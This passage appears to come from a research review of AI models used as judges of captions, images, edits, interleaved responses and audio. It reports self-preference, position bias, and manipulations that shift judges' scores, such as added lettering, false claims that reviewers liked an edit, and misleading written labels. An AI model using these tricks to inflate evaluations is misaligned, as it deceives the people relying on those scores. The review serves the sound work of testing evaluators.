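| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
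| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

If judges did not favour their own outputs, about half of the scores should be negative. The results are therefore good evidence that self-preference was common among these models, which date from 2025 or earlier. The results don't prove that every model was biased, because one judge's bias can raise another's score. The lowest scores are the least certain.

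InternVL2.5-8B's philautia score of 3.03 is extreme, because no number in a set of twelve can lie more than 3.32 standard deviations above the average. But standardising by generator removes the original scale. A score of 3 means that the judge is far from the others relative to the spread of scores, so the gap in points may still be small if the others nearly agree.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest philautia score with references, but this is misleading. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so harshly that LLaVA-1.5's value in Qwen's row was −3.25, the lowest in the matrix. This outlier inflates the row's standard deviation and shrinks the other eleven values, so none of them can exceed about 0.95. Qwen therefore could not have received a high score however much it favoured itself. When Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's score rose from 0.49 to 0.934.

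With human-written references, GPT-4o looks the least biased of the rest, but without them its score of 1.08 is close to those of several small open models. On average, the eleven models favoured their own captions more with references (1.75) than without (1.48). Molmo's score fell by two thirds when the references were removed, while GPT-4o's nearly doubled. Developers should therefore measure self-preference with the prompt the judge will actually use.

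Some of the bias may start when a model misreads an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, although the image showed no beekeeper. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it 100, well above its average of 76 for its own captions. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its own caption 94.

The researchers present these cases as self-preference. But a model that mistakenly sees a beekeeper when it writes a caption will probably make the same mistake when it judges. Like the text judges that couldn't solve a problem, it may then favour its own caption because the caption seems accurate. The control by Roytburg and colleagues could test this if the judge scored another model's caption with the same mistake. Rewording a caption to hide its author won't help if the judge misreads the image.

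### Favour for related models

Judges can also favour models that share components or training data with them. Four of the twelve models use versions of the Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Of the twelve pairings in which one of these four judges another, nine had positive values. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had a higher count.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. Twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, and the pairings aren't independent, because each model appears in several of them.

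LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors. Without references, its values were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision, both slightly higher than its 1.26 for itself. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, the component that passes image information to the language model, and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. These links could explain the higher values, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining any model without the shared parts.

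Models from different developers can favour each other too. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 did so strongly, and Koyama and colleagues can't explain why because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's training data. A judge from another company therefore isn't necessarily neutral. The same caution applies when a judge compares pictures and one comes from an image generator made by the judge's own developer.

### Can other judges stand in for quality?

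Philautia-Eval uses the judges' shared opinion of a model's captions as the measure of caption quality. If all twelve judges overrate a certain style, the method removes that preference along with real differences in quality. A model that writes in that style will then seem better than it is, without any judge appearing biased.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine text models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used this formula, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors:

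Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Models that read images have similar overlaps. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them on questions about pictures. Their results correlated at 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across families, so most of the overlap remained between unrelated models. On the main benchmark, the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. These studies measured right and wrong answers rather than preferences between captions, but their results make it risky to treat agreement among models as proof of quality.

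Human ratings of a sample of the 54,000 captions would provide an independent check. If people rated Gemini's captions as highly as Gemini did, its score would partly reflect more accurate judging than its peers'. The study also covers only one-sentence captions, which show little of a model's habits of style and reasoning. Self-preference could be stronger or weaker in long answers about charts or documents.

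### Combining several judges

If each judge favours its own outputs, averaging several judges should dilute the effect. Koyama and colleagues built such an ensemble, Pomms. A selection procedure adds judges one at a time, and a simple regression sets their weights so that the combined score predicts human ratings. The researchers trained the weights on Nebula, a set of human-rated captions, and tested the ensemble on separate Nebula captions and on an older benchmark, Flickr8k-Expert.

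The table gives agreement with human ratings as Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order the same items. Identical orderings score 100 and unrelated ones about 0. None of these judges saw reference captions in the self-preference tests.

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
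| With Eagle2 added | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| With LLaVA-OneVision added | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| With DeepSeek-VL2 added | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL added | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| With Phi-3.5-Vision added | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

The researchers prefer the five-judge version because its philautia score of 0.15 is closest to zero. Its agreement with people was about the same as GPT-4o's alone on Nebula (56.4 against 56.1) but lower on Flickr8k-Expert (59.0 against 61.5). Flickr8k-Expert is the harder test because the weights came from Nebula data.

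The three-judge version seems better for most uses. It cuts the philautia score to 0.45, agrees with people slightly more than GPT-4o does on both benchmarks, and needs two fewer calls per caption than the five-judge version.

The five-judge ensemble scored 0.15 overall, but its values for individual generators ranged from −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision, one of its own members, to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. It would therefore still be biased when comparing LLaVA-OneVision with Qwen2.5-VL, though less than many single judges.

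An ensemble also has a built-in advantage on this measure, because Philautia-Eval defines bias as a departure from the other judges, and an average of several judges will naturally be close to the rest. Gains in agreement with human ratings, a more independent test, were small or absent. Averaging can cancel each judge's favour for itself, but not a preference that all the members share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open text judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and that switching model families did not remove their shared errors.

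A cheaper option for developers who already use several judges is to ignore each judge's scores for its own outputs. In the invented example, B and C tie at an average of −0.41 when all the scores are standardised by judge and included. Without the scores that the models gave themselves, B averages −0.61 and C −1.22, so C falls behind B. Favour for related models remains unless the developer also leaves out the scores that judges gave to those models.

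If only one judge is available, changing its prompt may help. Yang and colleagues had text judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They didn't test this on judges that read images, which may repeat their own misreading of an image when comparing each quality.

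## Judging generated images and text-and-image responses

A judge of generated images has to check a picture against a request, rather than check what a written answer claims about a picture. If a user asks for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow, the judge has to count the birds, recognise the setting and the action, and notice faults that the request doesn't mention, such as a missing leg. It also has to decide whether a beautiful picture of four flamingos is better than a dull picture of three. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) lists looks, realism and creativity alongside the match to the prompt, and notes that these qualities are often subjective.

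The weight given to each quality can decide which system ranks first. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), users supply reference pictures and drawn instructions, such as arrows and layout boxes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 4.57 for following the drawn instructions and 9.39 for leaving no trace of them in the finished image. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 5.67 and 6.27. GPT-Image-1.5 has the higher average across six criteria, 7.60 to 6.96, but a user who mainly wants the instructions followed would choose Nano Banana Pro.

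Judges are weakest on small defects. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with human ratings and found rank correlations from 0.57 for coherence to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as those between two people. But on visual defects, the judge's ratings agreed with human ratings less than human ratings agreed with each other. The judge penalized unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts too little.

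This leniency matters more when a model has already selected the images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared training an image generator with reinforcement learning to generating 16 images and letting a vision-language model pick one. Three judges from two model families, including one four times as large as the main judge, all passed far more of the wrong images from the second method than from the first. As a result, their verdicts showed a smaller gap between the methods than people's did. This is probably because the picking model rejects images with errors it can detect, so the wrong images that remain have errors that other judges also tend to miss.

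### Irrelevant changes to a generated image

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* tested whether changes unrelated to a request can raise an image's score. The researchers built a set of 500 images of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and the researchers altered some details, such as changing three flamingos to four, before OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generated the images. As a result, many images matched the original request only partly. People rated the match from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.57.

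Eight judges scored the images from 0 to 5, both unaltered and with altered lighting and tone, added text, borders, marks around objects, or cosmetic filters on faces. The table averages the results over the five types of image. Of the three kinds of added text, the last column covers the one with the most consistent effect.

| Judge | Unaltered score | Effect of brightness | Effect of added text |
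|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.02 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.13 | +0.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.12 | +0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.20 | +0.82 |

The added text raised every judge's average score for every type of image. Marks around objects raised the scores given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by about half a point and those given by GPT-4.1 by 0.17 points, but had little effect on the other judges' scores. The cosmetic filter raised the scores given by four judges and lowered those given by the other four. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

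The effects, reported as percentages, can look dramatic because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o's largest percentage increase, 80.2%, was from 1.14 to 2.05, or 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

They also tried several settings for most of the changes, up to 16 for brightness, and reported the one with the greatest effect on each judge and type of image. This selection alone can produce apparent increases. If a change had no real effect, and chance decided which of the original and five altered versions got the highest average, an altered version would beat the original five times out of six. The "attack success rate", the share of cases in which the score rose, was about 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 68% for GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of bias. The small brightness effects could also be due to selection, but increases of half a point or more are much harder to explain this way.

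Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, or asking it to reason step by step, didn't help much. On average, the seven image changes tested raised the scores it gave by 0.07 points under the standard prompt, 0.07 with the warning and 0.09 with reasoning. The warning lowered the scores of altered and unaltered images alike, which made the judge stricter but no fairer. Reasoning appears to help when some of the increases are expressed as percentages, but only because it raised the starting score from 1.36 to 1.72.

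Pairwise comparison didn't remove the bias either. The researchers generated a second image for each request and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two, in both orders to cancel position bias. The first image's win rate rose after they altered it. In four of the five types of image, the first images won no more often than the second ones before the change, but more often afterward. A developer who ranks image generators by such comparisons could therefore get the order wrong if one generator tends to add lettering or frames.

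### Edited images

A judge of image editing sees the original picture, the instruction and the result. It has to check that the result makes the requested change and leaves the rest of the picture the same. This makes it harder to test for bias, because adding a border or brightening the result may itself count as an unwanted edit.

Huang and colleagues, whose order-swap results appear earlier, tried to deal with this in an audit of 1,196 edits. Each judge rated instruction-following, edit quality and preservation of other details from 1 to 10. The researchers applied each visual change at a fixed strength and had people examine 30 examples of it to see whether it affected the requested edit. Only one change, a magnified inset, raised serious doubts. The researchers also ran this check with AI models, but the results were less convincing because GPT-4o-mini rarely noticed when an edit had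 been deliberately undone, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did notice, was also one of the judges under test.

The table shows how much seven of the changes moved the rating for edit quality.

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | VIEScore (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that reviewers liked the edit | +0.62 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.48 |
| Name of the generator | −0.13 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
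| Brighter image | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Black border | −0.45 | −0.34 | +0.02 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Word printed on the image | −1.07 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.97 | −0.55 |
| Box around the edited area | −0.95 | −1.17 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| Unrelated sticker | −1.06 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.26 | −0.82 |

The false claim about other reviewers led all five judges to give higher ratings, although it contained no information about the picture. In pairwise comparisons, a false claim that most people preferred one edit lowered every judge's agreement with human preferences when it favoured the edit people had rejected, and raised it when it favoured the edit they had preferred.

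Visible additions mostly lowered the ratings, whereas similar additions had raised scores in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. One likely reason is that a judge of edits can see that the original picture had no sticker or box, and may treat the addition as the editor's mistake. The earlier study also selected the settings that raised scores most, and many of its images started with low scores that had more room to rise than to fall.

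Some of these penalties may be fair. An image with an added sticker does preserve less of the original's detail, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need human ratings of both versions to separate bias from legitimate penalties. The instruction-following rating is a cleaner test of bias. The sticker was outside the edited area and covered at most 4% of the picture, so it had no bearing on whether an instruction such as turning a car red had been followed. The judges still lowered this rating by 0.63 to 1.04 points.

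Random error was also large for some judges. When Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the same edit twice, its instruction-following rating changed by about 1.4 points on average, compared with 0.2 for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues rank Gemini last for rating stability under irrelevant changes, but those changes moved its ratings by only 1.3 points on average, no more than repeating the rating did. Its low rank therefore mostly reflects noise. Yet Gemini was the most consistent of the five judges when two edits swapped order, so a judge with erratic scores can still be fairly reliable in comparisons.

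The penalties varied between images, so they could change rankings as well as scores. Excluding the doubtful inset, Huang and colleagues found 34 significant changes in how well the judges' ratings matched the human ordering of edits, and 33 were for the worse. A box around the edited area was the most consistent cause. With VIEScore, it lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.14 on one benchmark and 0.21 on another. Developers who highlight the edited area to help a judge may therefore make its rankings worse.

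### Responses that mix text and images

An interleaved response alternates text and images, as in a travel guide or a recipe with a picture for each step. The judge has to assess the writing, the pictures, how well the two match, and whether objects stay consistent from one picture to the next.

*OpenING* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 5,400 examples covering 56 such tasks and tested ten systems on it, including one that combined text from GPT-4o with pictures from DALL·E 3. People compared the systems' responses with one another and with human-made answers, and picked the slightly better one even when they would rather have called a tie. GPT-4o judged the same pairs, including some that contained text it had written.

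The researchers also trained a judge, IntJudge, from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, using 6,014 pairs from their human comparisons and 25,982 pairs they built automatically. In each automatic pair, a system answered once with access to a human-made reference answer and once without it, and the answer produced with the reference counted as the winner. Adding these pairs raised IntJudge's agreement with people by 7.8% on systems it had not seen in training.

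Here is how often each judge agreed with people under three ways of handling ties:

| Judge | Winner required (%) | Ties allowed (%) | Ties left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.08 | 51.93 | 74.58 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 61.61 | 32.81 | 80.77 |
| IntJudge | 82.42 | 66.45 | 91.11 |

GPT-4o's agreement fell sharply when ties were allowed, partly because it almost never called one. In comparisons involving its own system, people called a tie about 20% of the time and GPT-4o less than 1%. The untrained Qwen model beat GPT-4o in the last column, although it was much worse when it had to pick a winner. All these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

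Zhou and colleagues say that GPT-4o is biased towards its own outputs. These are the win rates behind that claim, with a winner required in every pair:

| Response from | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | IntJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83.28 | 82.49 | 87.46 |
| GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 | 78.42 | 85.70 | 85.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 with Flux | 65.57 | 71.75 | 68.30 |
| SEED-X | 51.98 | 54.82 | 49.86 |
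| NExT-GPT | 33.67 | 22.61 | 30.96 |

GPT-4o gave its own system a win rate 7.3 points higher than people did, and ranked it above the human-made answers. But it also gave the rival system from Gemini and Flux a win rate 6.2 points higher. IntJudge, which has no connection to GPT-4o's developer and was not trained on the responses of GPT-4o's system, gave that system a win rate 6.6 points higher than people did, so most of the increase doesn't seem to depend on which model is judging.

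A simpler explanation is that people disagree with one another at random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. A more consistent judge will give strong systems higher win rates and weak ones lower rates, as GPT-4o did when it gave NExT-GPT a lower rate than people did. Random disagreement can't explain why the human-made answers, which people rated highest, did no better with GPT-4o than with people, but 4.2 points better with IntJudge. GPT-4o may have undervalued human-made answers, perhaps because their text was plainer, rather than favoured its own system. Replacing GPT-4o's text with equally good text by another model, while keeping the pictures, would help to show which of these happened.

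### Favour for a developer's own image generator

Familiar wording may explain why models prefer their own text, and Koyama and colleagues suggest it may also explain self-preference in captions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference in text as small, variable and largely a matter of style. It cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced this preference by a third to a half.

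This explanation may not apply to images. The judge and the image generator are often separate systems, as GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 were in *OpenING*. A judge that assigns probabilities only to text also has no measure of how familiar a picture is. A model that generates images itself, token by token, could in principle have one.

Judges could still favour a related generator for other reasons. The two may share training data, or the developer may have trained the generator to raise the judge's scores. In an interleaved response, the judge model may still have written the text.

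Some evidence of favouritism comes from systems in which the judged model writes the text or code behind the visuals. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 produced explanations with diagrams, then scored their own work and each other's. Gemini gave its own explanations 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave them 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own 81.8%, about 20.6 points more than Gemini did. *EduIllustrate* concludes that Gemini's self-preference is smaller, but this assumes that the two judges are equally strict. GPT-5 scored the two systems nearly equally, while Gemini scored itself more than 27 points higher than GPT-5. If GPT-5's scores were right, most of the bias was Gemini's, but only human ratings could settle this.

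*VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested newer models that write code to generate videos. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated its own videos 0.16 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own 0.20 points higher. Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for its own videos and rated the Gemini models as a group slightly lower than the other judges did.

Judges have so far shown little sign of favouring their own company's dedicated image generators. In *VIF-Bench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored their own company's generator slightly lower than the other judge did. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 an average of 7.55, while Gemini gave it 7.65. Gemini gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 6.80, while GPT-5 gave it 7.13.

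*MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini-3-Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and the same three generators, one from OpenAI and two from Google, took the top three places, though some of the lower places changed. The test is limited because the checklists that guided both judges came from Gemini, and a bias of a few points wouldn't necessarily change the top three.

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) had AI models add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted or rejected each result. GPT-4o didn't favour the edits by OpenAI's generator. Gemini accepted fewer of the edits by Google's generator than the other judges did, but it was stricter in general, accepting about 44% overall, while each of the others accepted over 70%.

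None of these comparisons separates the judge's favouritism from the quality of the images. *VIF-Bench* includes human ratings for 168 images but uses them to check overall agreement. Huang and colleagues' experiment tests only whether naming the generator affects the rating, but a judge could favour a generator's style without knowing its name.

No published study appears to have run a controlled test of whether judges favour images from their own developer's generators. Such a test would compare ratings by judges from several companies with human ratings of the same images, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did for text.

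## Judging audio, video and other any-to-any outputs

An any-to-any model may answer a question with a video or turn a photograph into a soundtrack, so its judge has to handle a request in one medium and a response in another. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 15 pairings of input and output. In the five understanding tasks, the response is text about a written prompt, an image, a video, an audio recording, or a video with sound. In the ten generation tasks, the response is an image, a video or an audio recording.

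Each pairing has 100 prompts from existing datasets, 1,500 in all. Four models responded to each prompt, which gave 6,000 responses to score from 1 to 5. The researchers also formed two pairs of responses per prompt to compare, for a total of 9,000 items. They describe the human raters as ten experts, but in an appendix they identify the raters as ten of the authors and two volunteers. These raters know the task well, but they may share the authors' ideas about what makes a response good.

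The five judges were GPT-4o and four Google models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o couldn't process sound and pictures together, so on tasks that needed both, an audio version replaced it and received a written caption in place of the input. For example, when comparing two soundtracks for a video, the audio version received the soundtracks but only a written description of the video.

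### Understanding and generation

With a plain prompt that asked for an overall verdict and ties allowed, GPT-4o agreed with people on 61.2% of understanding pairs and 52.6% of generation pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well, at 60.5% and 54.7%. Without ties, GPT-4o's agreement was 77.6% and 69.8%. The table shows the results by task with ties allowed, for the plain prompt and for one with a checklist.

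| Input → response | GPT-4o, plain (%) | GPT-4o, checklist (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 52.5 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Image → text | 73.0 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Video → text | 58.0 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Audio → text | 69.5 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Video with sound → text | 53.0 | 70.9 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| Text → image | 52.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 26.5 |
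| Text → video | 56.0 | 25.4 | 56.0 | 69.9 |
| Text → audio | 26.0 | 45.8 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Image → image | 49.0 | 69.2 | 57.0 | 65.4 |
| Image → video | 42.0 | 43.3 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Image → audio | 68.0 | 10.1 | 69.0 | 66.3 |
| Video → video | 78.0 | 3.1 | 88.5 | 89.8 |
| Video → audio | 38.0 | 38.7 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Audio → video | 58.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 45.3 |
| Audio → audio | 57.5 | 12.3 | 67.5 | 64.3 |

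Pu and colleagues conclude that the medium of the response matters more than the medium of the input, and that judges' agreement with people falls from text and images to video and audio. With a plain prompt, agreement doesn't fall that steadily. GPT-4o's averages 51% for images, 59% for video and 47% for audio, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people less often on text-only tasks than on six of the ten generation tasks.

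The difficulty of the pairs probably explains some of this. In video editing, people preferred the second response in 86.5% of pairs, which suggests that the better system was usually listed second. Always picking the second response would match people's preferences more often than GPT-4o did (78.0%) and almost as often as Gemini did (88.5%). Without video editing, GPT-4o's average for video falls to 52%.

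The researchers suggest that models are best at judging tasks they can do themselves. That would fit the gap between understanding and generation, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing judges that differ only in what they can generate.

### What the checklist changed

The checklist prompt covers six criteria: relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted specific items for every prompt, and people selected and refined them. For audio and video, it wrote a caption first and drafted the items from that, because it followed instructions poorly when working directly from the media. Details missing from the caption were therefore likely to be missing from the draft too.

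On understanding tasks, the checklist raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement on pairs from 60.5% to 70.6%, and the correlation of its scores with human scores from 0.456 to 0.745. On generation tasks, its agreement on pairs hardly changed (54.7% to 53.8%), but the correlation rose from 0.327 to 0.494. Gemini may have had an advantage because it drafted the checklists. The human selection may also have passed the raters' priorities on to the judges.

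GPT-4o's agreement on generation pairs fell to 30.3% with the checklist, mainly because it stopped naming winners. It called a tie in every verdict on image and video editing, so its agreement rates in the table, 69.2% for image editing and 3.1% for video editing, equal the shares of verdicts in which people called a tie. Its agreement on image editing therefore appears to improve from 49.0% to 69.2%, although its verdicts no longer distinguished between any two images.

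The two prompts also measure slightly different things. Agreement under the checklist prompt appears to be an average over the six criteria, while the plain prompt produces one overall verdict. People called ties in 38.5% of pairs when they judged image edits overall, far fewer than when they judged the criteria separately.

Pu and colleagues trace GPT-4o's failures partly to hallucination. In one case, it invented content that neither response contained and confused the input with the responses. Some criteria, such as coherence, also hardly apply to some media, such as soundtracks. In these cases, people tended to choose by overall quality, while the model judges often called a tie.

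A checklist can help or mislead a judge. In one video task, it led the judge to lower a creativity score from 4 to 2, closer to the human rating. In another task, the checklist was meant to verify that a picture of a gun contained nothing harmful, but Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the gun itself as harmful and scored trustworthiness very low.

The paper's main figures, 66.6% for understanding and 53.4% for generation, come from a majority vote of the five judges using the checklist. Gemini 1.5 Pro alone did slightly better on both kinds of task.

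### Do audio judges hear how something is said?

A model that judges speech can often pick the better response from the words alone. To test whether it also takes delivery into account, researchers need comparisons in which the better response can't be identified from the transcript.

*AudioJudge* gave GPT-4o-Audio several such tasks. With a basic prompt, it correctly judged whether two pronunciations of a word matched in 46.0% of cases, and which of two utterances was faster in 46.9%, no better than guessing. It did better at telling whether two clips had the same speaker (61.5%) and at comparing sound quality and naturalness (65.5% to 70.5%). Two human annotators scored between 69.5% and 83.0% on the same tasks. Joining the two clips into one recording raised the model's accuracy to 66.0% on pronunciation but only to 54.2% on speed.

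These weaknesses hardly show when the judge ranks whole systems. On spoken versions of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems correlated at 0.902 with the human ranking. But the humans had voted on written answers, so a judge could do well on this test by considering only the words.

A second test used 82 spoken instructions that also asked for things such as an accent, an emotion or a whistle. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of 13 systems correlated with people's at 0.731, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.846. Using separate prompts for content, sound quality and delivery, then taking a majority vote, raised the correlations to 0.802 and 0.912. As with length bias, though, a good ranking doesn't mean the individual verdicts are reliable enough to use as training labels.

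In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested newer models with the words held fixed. They had a speech generator say each of 189 sentences in two contrasting tones, such as angry and sad. They also made two spoken replies, one suited to each tone. The judge heard one version of the sentence and chose between the replies. Each reply is right for one version and wrong for the other, so a judge that uses only the words scores 50%, as does one that always prefers the gentler reply.

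In an easier variant, the judge heard both versions and matched each with a reply. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the eleven judges, with and without a hint to listen for emotion.

| Judge | One version, no hint (%) | One version, hint (%) | Both versions, hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
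| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Pro | 48.8 | 59.8 | 53.6 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 52.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0 | 47.1 | 54.1 |

The Gemini models could evidently detect the difference, but they made little use of it when given only one version, as judges normally are. One possible reason is that matching requires the judge to use each reply once, so a general preference for one reply can't decide both answers.

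To locate the failures, Miller and colleagues also asked each judge to name the emotion in the recording, and to choose a reply when told the emotion in writing. On items where Gemini 3 Pro got both right, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to judge from the recording. Similarly, image judges can answer a visual question correctly and then prefer the response that gets it wrong. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

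The single sentences weren't always clear to people either. Five human listeners scored between 62% and 100% on them, so a score of 65.3% is near the bottom of the human range. A second task uses whole conversations and gives stronger evidence. In each conversation, the user becomes frustrated after one of two failures by the assistant, and the right reply addresses the failure that caused the change in tone. People scored 88% to 92%, while every judge scored between 47% and 55% when it heard only one version of the conversation. With both versions and a hint to track the change in tone, Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4%.

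Most of the recordings were synthetic, but the pattern of failures was very similar when the researchers replaced the single sentences with recordings by human speakers.

### Trusting a written label over the sound

Some developers try to help an audio judge by giving it a written description of the recording, including a label from a specialised classifier. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that label is wrong. Six judges had to identify which of eight emotions an actor was expressing.

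Adding a wrong written label to the audio lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 47% to 10%, that of OpenAI's GPT-Audio from 29% to 0%, and that of Audio-Flamingo-3, an open model, from 68% to 38%. The same six judges also had to identify which of four languages a speaker was using. The four that could do this almost perfectly from the audio alone ignored the wrong label almost every time. Judges therefore seem to follow a written label mainly when they can't work out the answer from the sound, which is also when a developer is most likely to supply one.

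The label's position in the prompt also mattered. In a related test, GPT-Audio repeated a wrong reference label for emotion in 99% of cases when the label appeared as a hint in the scoring criteria, but in 45% when it came after the question.

### Order effects in audio

Position bias can be much stronger when the candidates are recordings. Park and colleagues joined two clips with a short tone between them, asked a judge which was better on some quality, then reversed the order and asked again. The table shows how often a judge chose the same position both times, and so changed which clip it preferred.

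| Judge | Clean or noisy (%) | Angry or neutral (%) | More natural (%) | Same speaker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 17 | 42 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38 | 27 | 55 | 49 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 60 | 47 | 87 | 80 |
| GPT-Audio | 97 | 36 | 76 | 82 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 100 | 10 | 87 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first column, one clip was clean and the other had noise as loud as the speech. The difference is easy to hear, but GPT-Audio and Audio-Flamingo-3 chose almost entirely by position. Audio-Flamingo-3 was very consistent on emotion, however, so a developer has to run the swap test on the actual task. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which is trained to write out its reasoning, always chose the first clip, while the version without this training did not. The tests are small, with 30 to 100 items per column, but gaps this large are unlikely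 to be due to chance.

Supplying the clips as separate files reduced GPT-Audio's rate on clean and noisy clips from 97% to 61%, but its choices were right only 39% of the time. Separate files raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate on the speaker task from 17% to 100%. Joining the clips had improved GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy in *AudioJudge*, so the best format depends on the judge and the task.

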